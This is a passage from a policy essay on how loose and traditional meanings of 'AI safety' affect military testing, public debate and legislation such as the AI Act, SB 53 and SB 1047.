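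The difference is easy to see in numbers. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, and Khlaaf and Myers West give the grades. At the third of four levels, a function may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. To be 95% confident of this from tests alone, a developer would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An official can check whether the developer ran those trials. If a developer claims only that its model won't cause a catastrophe, there is no stated rate to test and no obvious number of trials to run.

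This is good evidence that the usage is loose, but weaker evidence that loose usage has lowered a military standard. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a US defence task force that tested general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and that ended with a new unit for rapid experiments. They don't identify any system that was approved because an official misunderstood the term "safety case". Some officials were clearly not misled, including the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. A government might also accept more risk because it feared losing an arms race, even if it used the safety terms correctly.

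Khlaaf and Myers West are more persuasive about what the changed reputation of the word "safety" allows politicians to say. They quote a speech by the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said that the future of AI will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, for example, reliable power plants. Power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. Politicians can more easily dismiss safety as hand-wringing when their audience associates the word with speculation about rogue machines rather than with valves and alarms.

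Khlaaf and Myers West prefer the traditional definition of safety, and they count both data poisoning and training-set inference as dangers to military systems. An enemy could use personal information from a model's training data to find targets, and someone who tampered with the data or the weights could make a weapon strike the wrong place. Their position would disappoint critics who hope to use the traditional definition to exclude these problems from AI safety.

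Qi and colleagues warned that a law on "AI safety" might leave out attackers. The AI Act names data poisoning and SB 53 covers cyberattacks by AI models, so the laws described above do not support this concern. Such an omission seems more likely in a funding programme or a speech, where nobody has to define terms, than in a statute that lawyers have reviewed closely.

Policymakers can use the word "safety" in incompatible ways and still write clear rules. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. The Blueprint's section on safe systems includes discrimination, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang notes that a model could satisfy either document and violate the other. A developer who read both would still know what each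 required, because each described the harm it covered.

Wang thinks the loose word can even help, by letting groups with different concerns work together without first agreeing on a definition. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons in one document about safe and trustworthy AI. The risk is that the groups' projects can fail together. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, although some opponents of its civil rights provisions presumably had no objection to its weapons provisions. This fits Albergotti's fear about putting every concern under one name, but it doesn't prove him right, because a new president can revoke an order whatever it is called, and Trump also objected to this one as a burden on industry.

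So the claim that loose usage has harmed policy has more support for public debate and military testing than for legislation. Legislators can simply write the duty without the word "safety". A rule that requires checking the origin of training data applies to the waterworks whether its managers think of forged readings as a matter of safety, security or reliability. Article 15 already works much like this.

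The remedy covers only problems that somebody has thought of. A rule against data poisoning that mentions only attacks does not cover a developer who chooses every training example herself and finds that training on a narrow task has made her model misbehave far beyond that task. Broad terms such as "safety" and "robustness" leave room for such surprises, but people will disagree about what they include.

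Public bodies also need broad terms, since nobody can list in advance everything a research institute should study. Their independence therefore matters more than their names. The British government used one sentence in an announcement to end its AI Safety Institute's work on bias, and it could have done so without renaming the institute.
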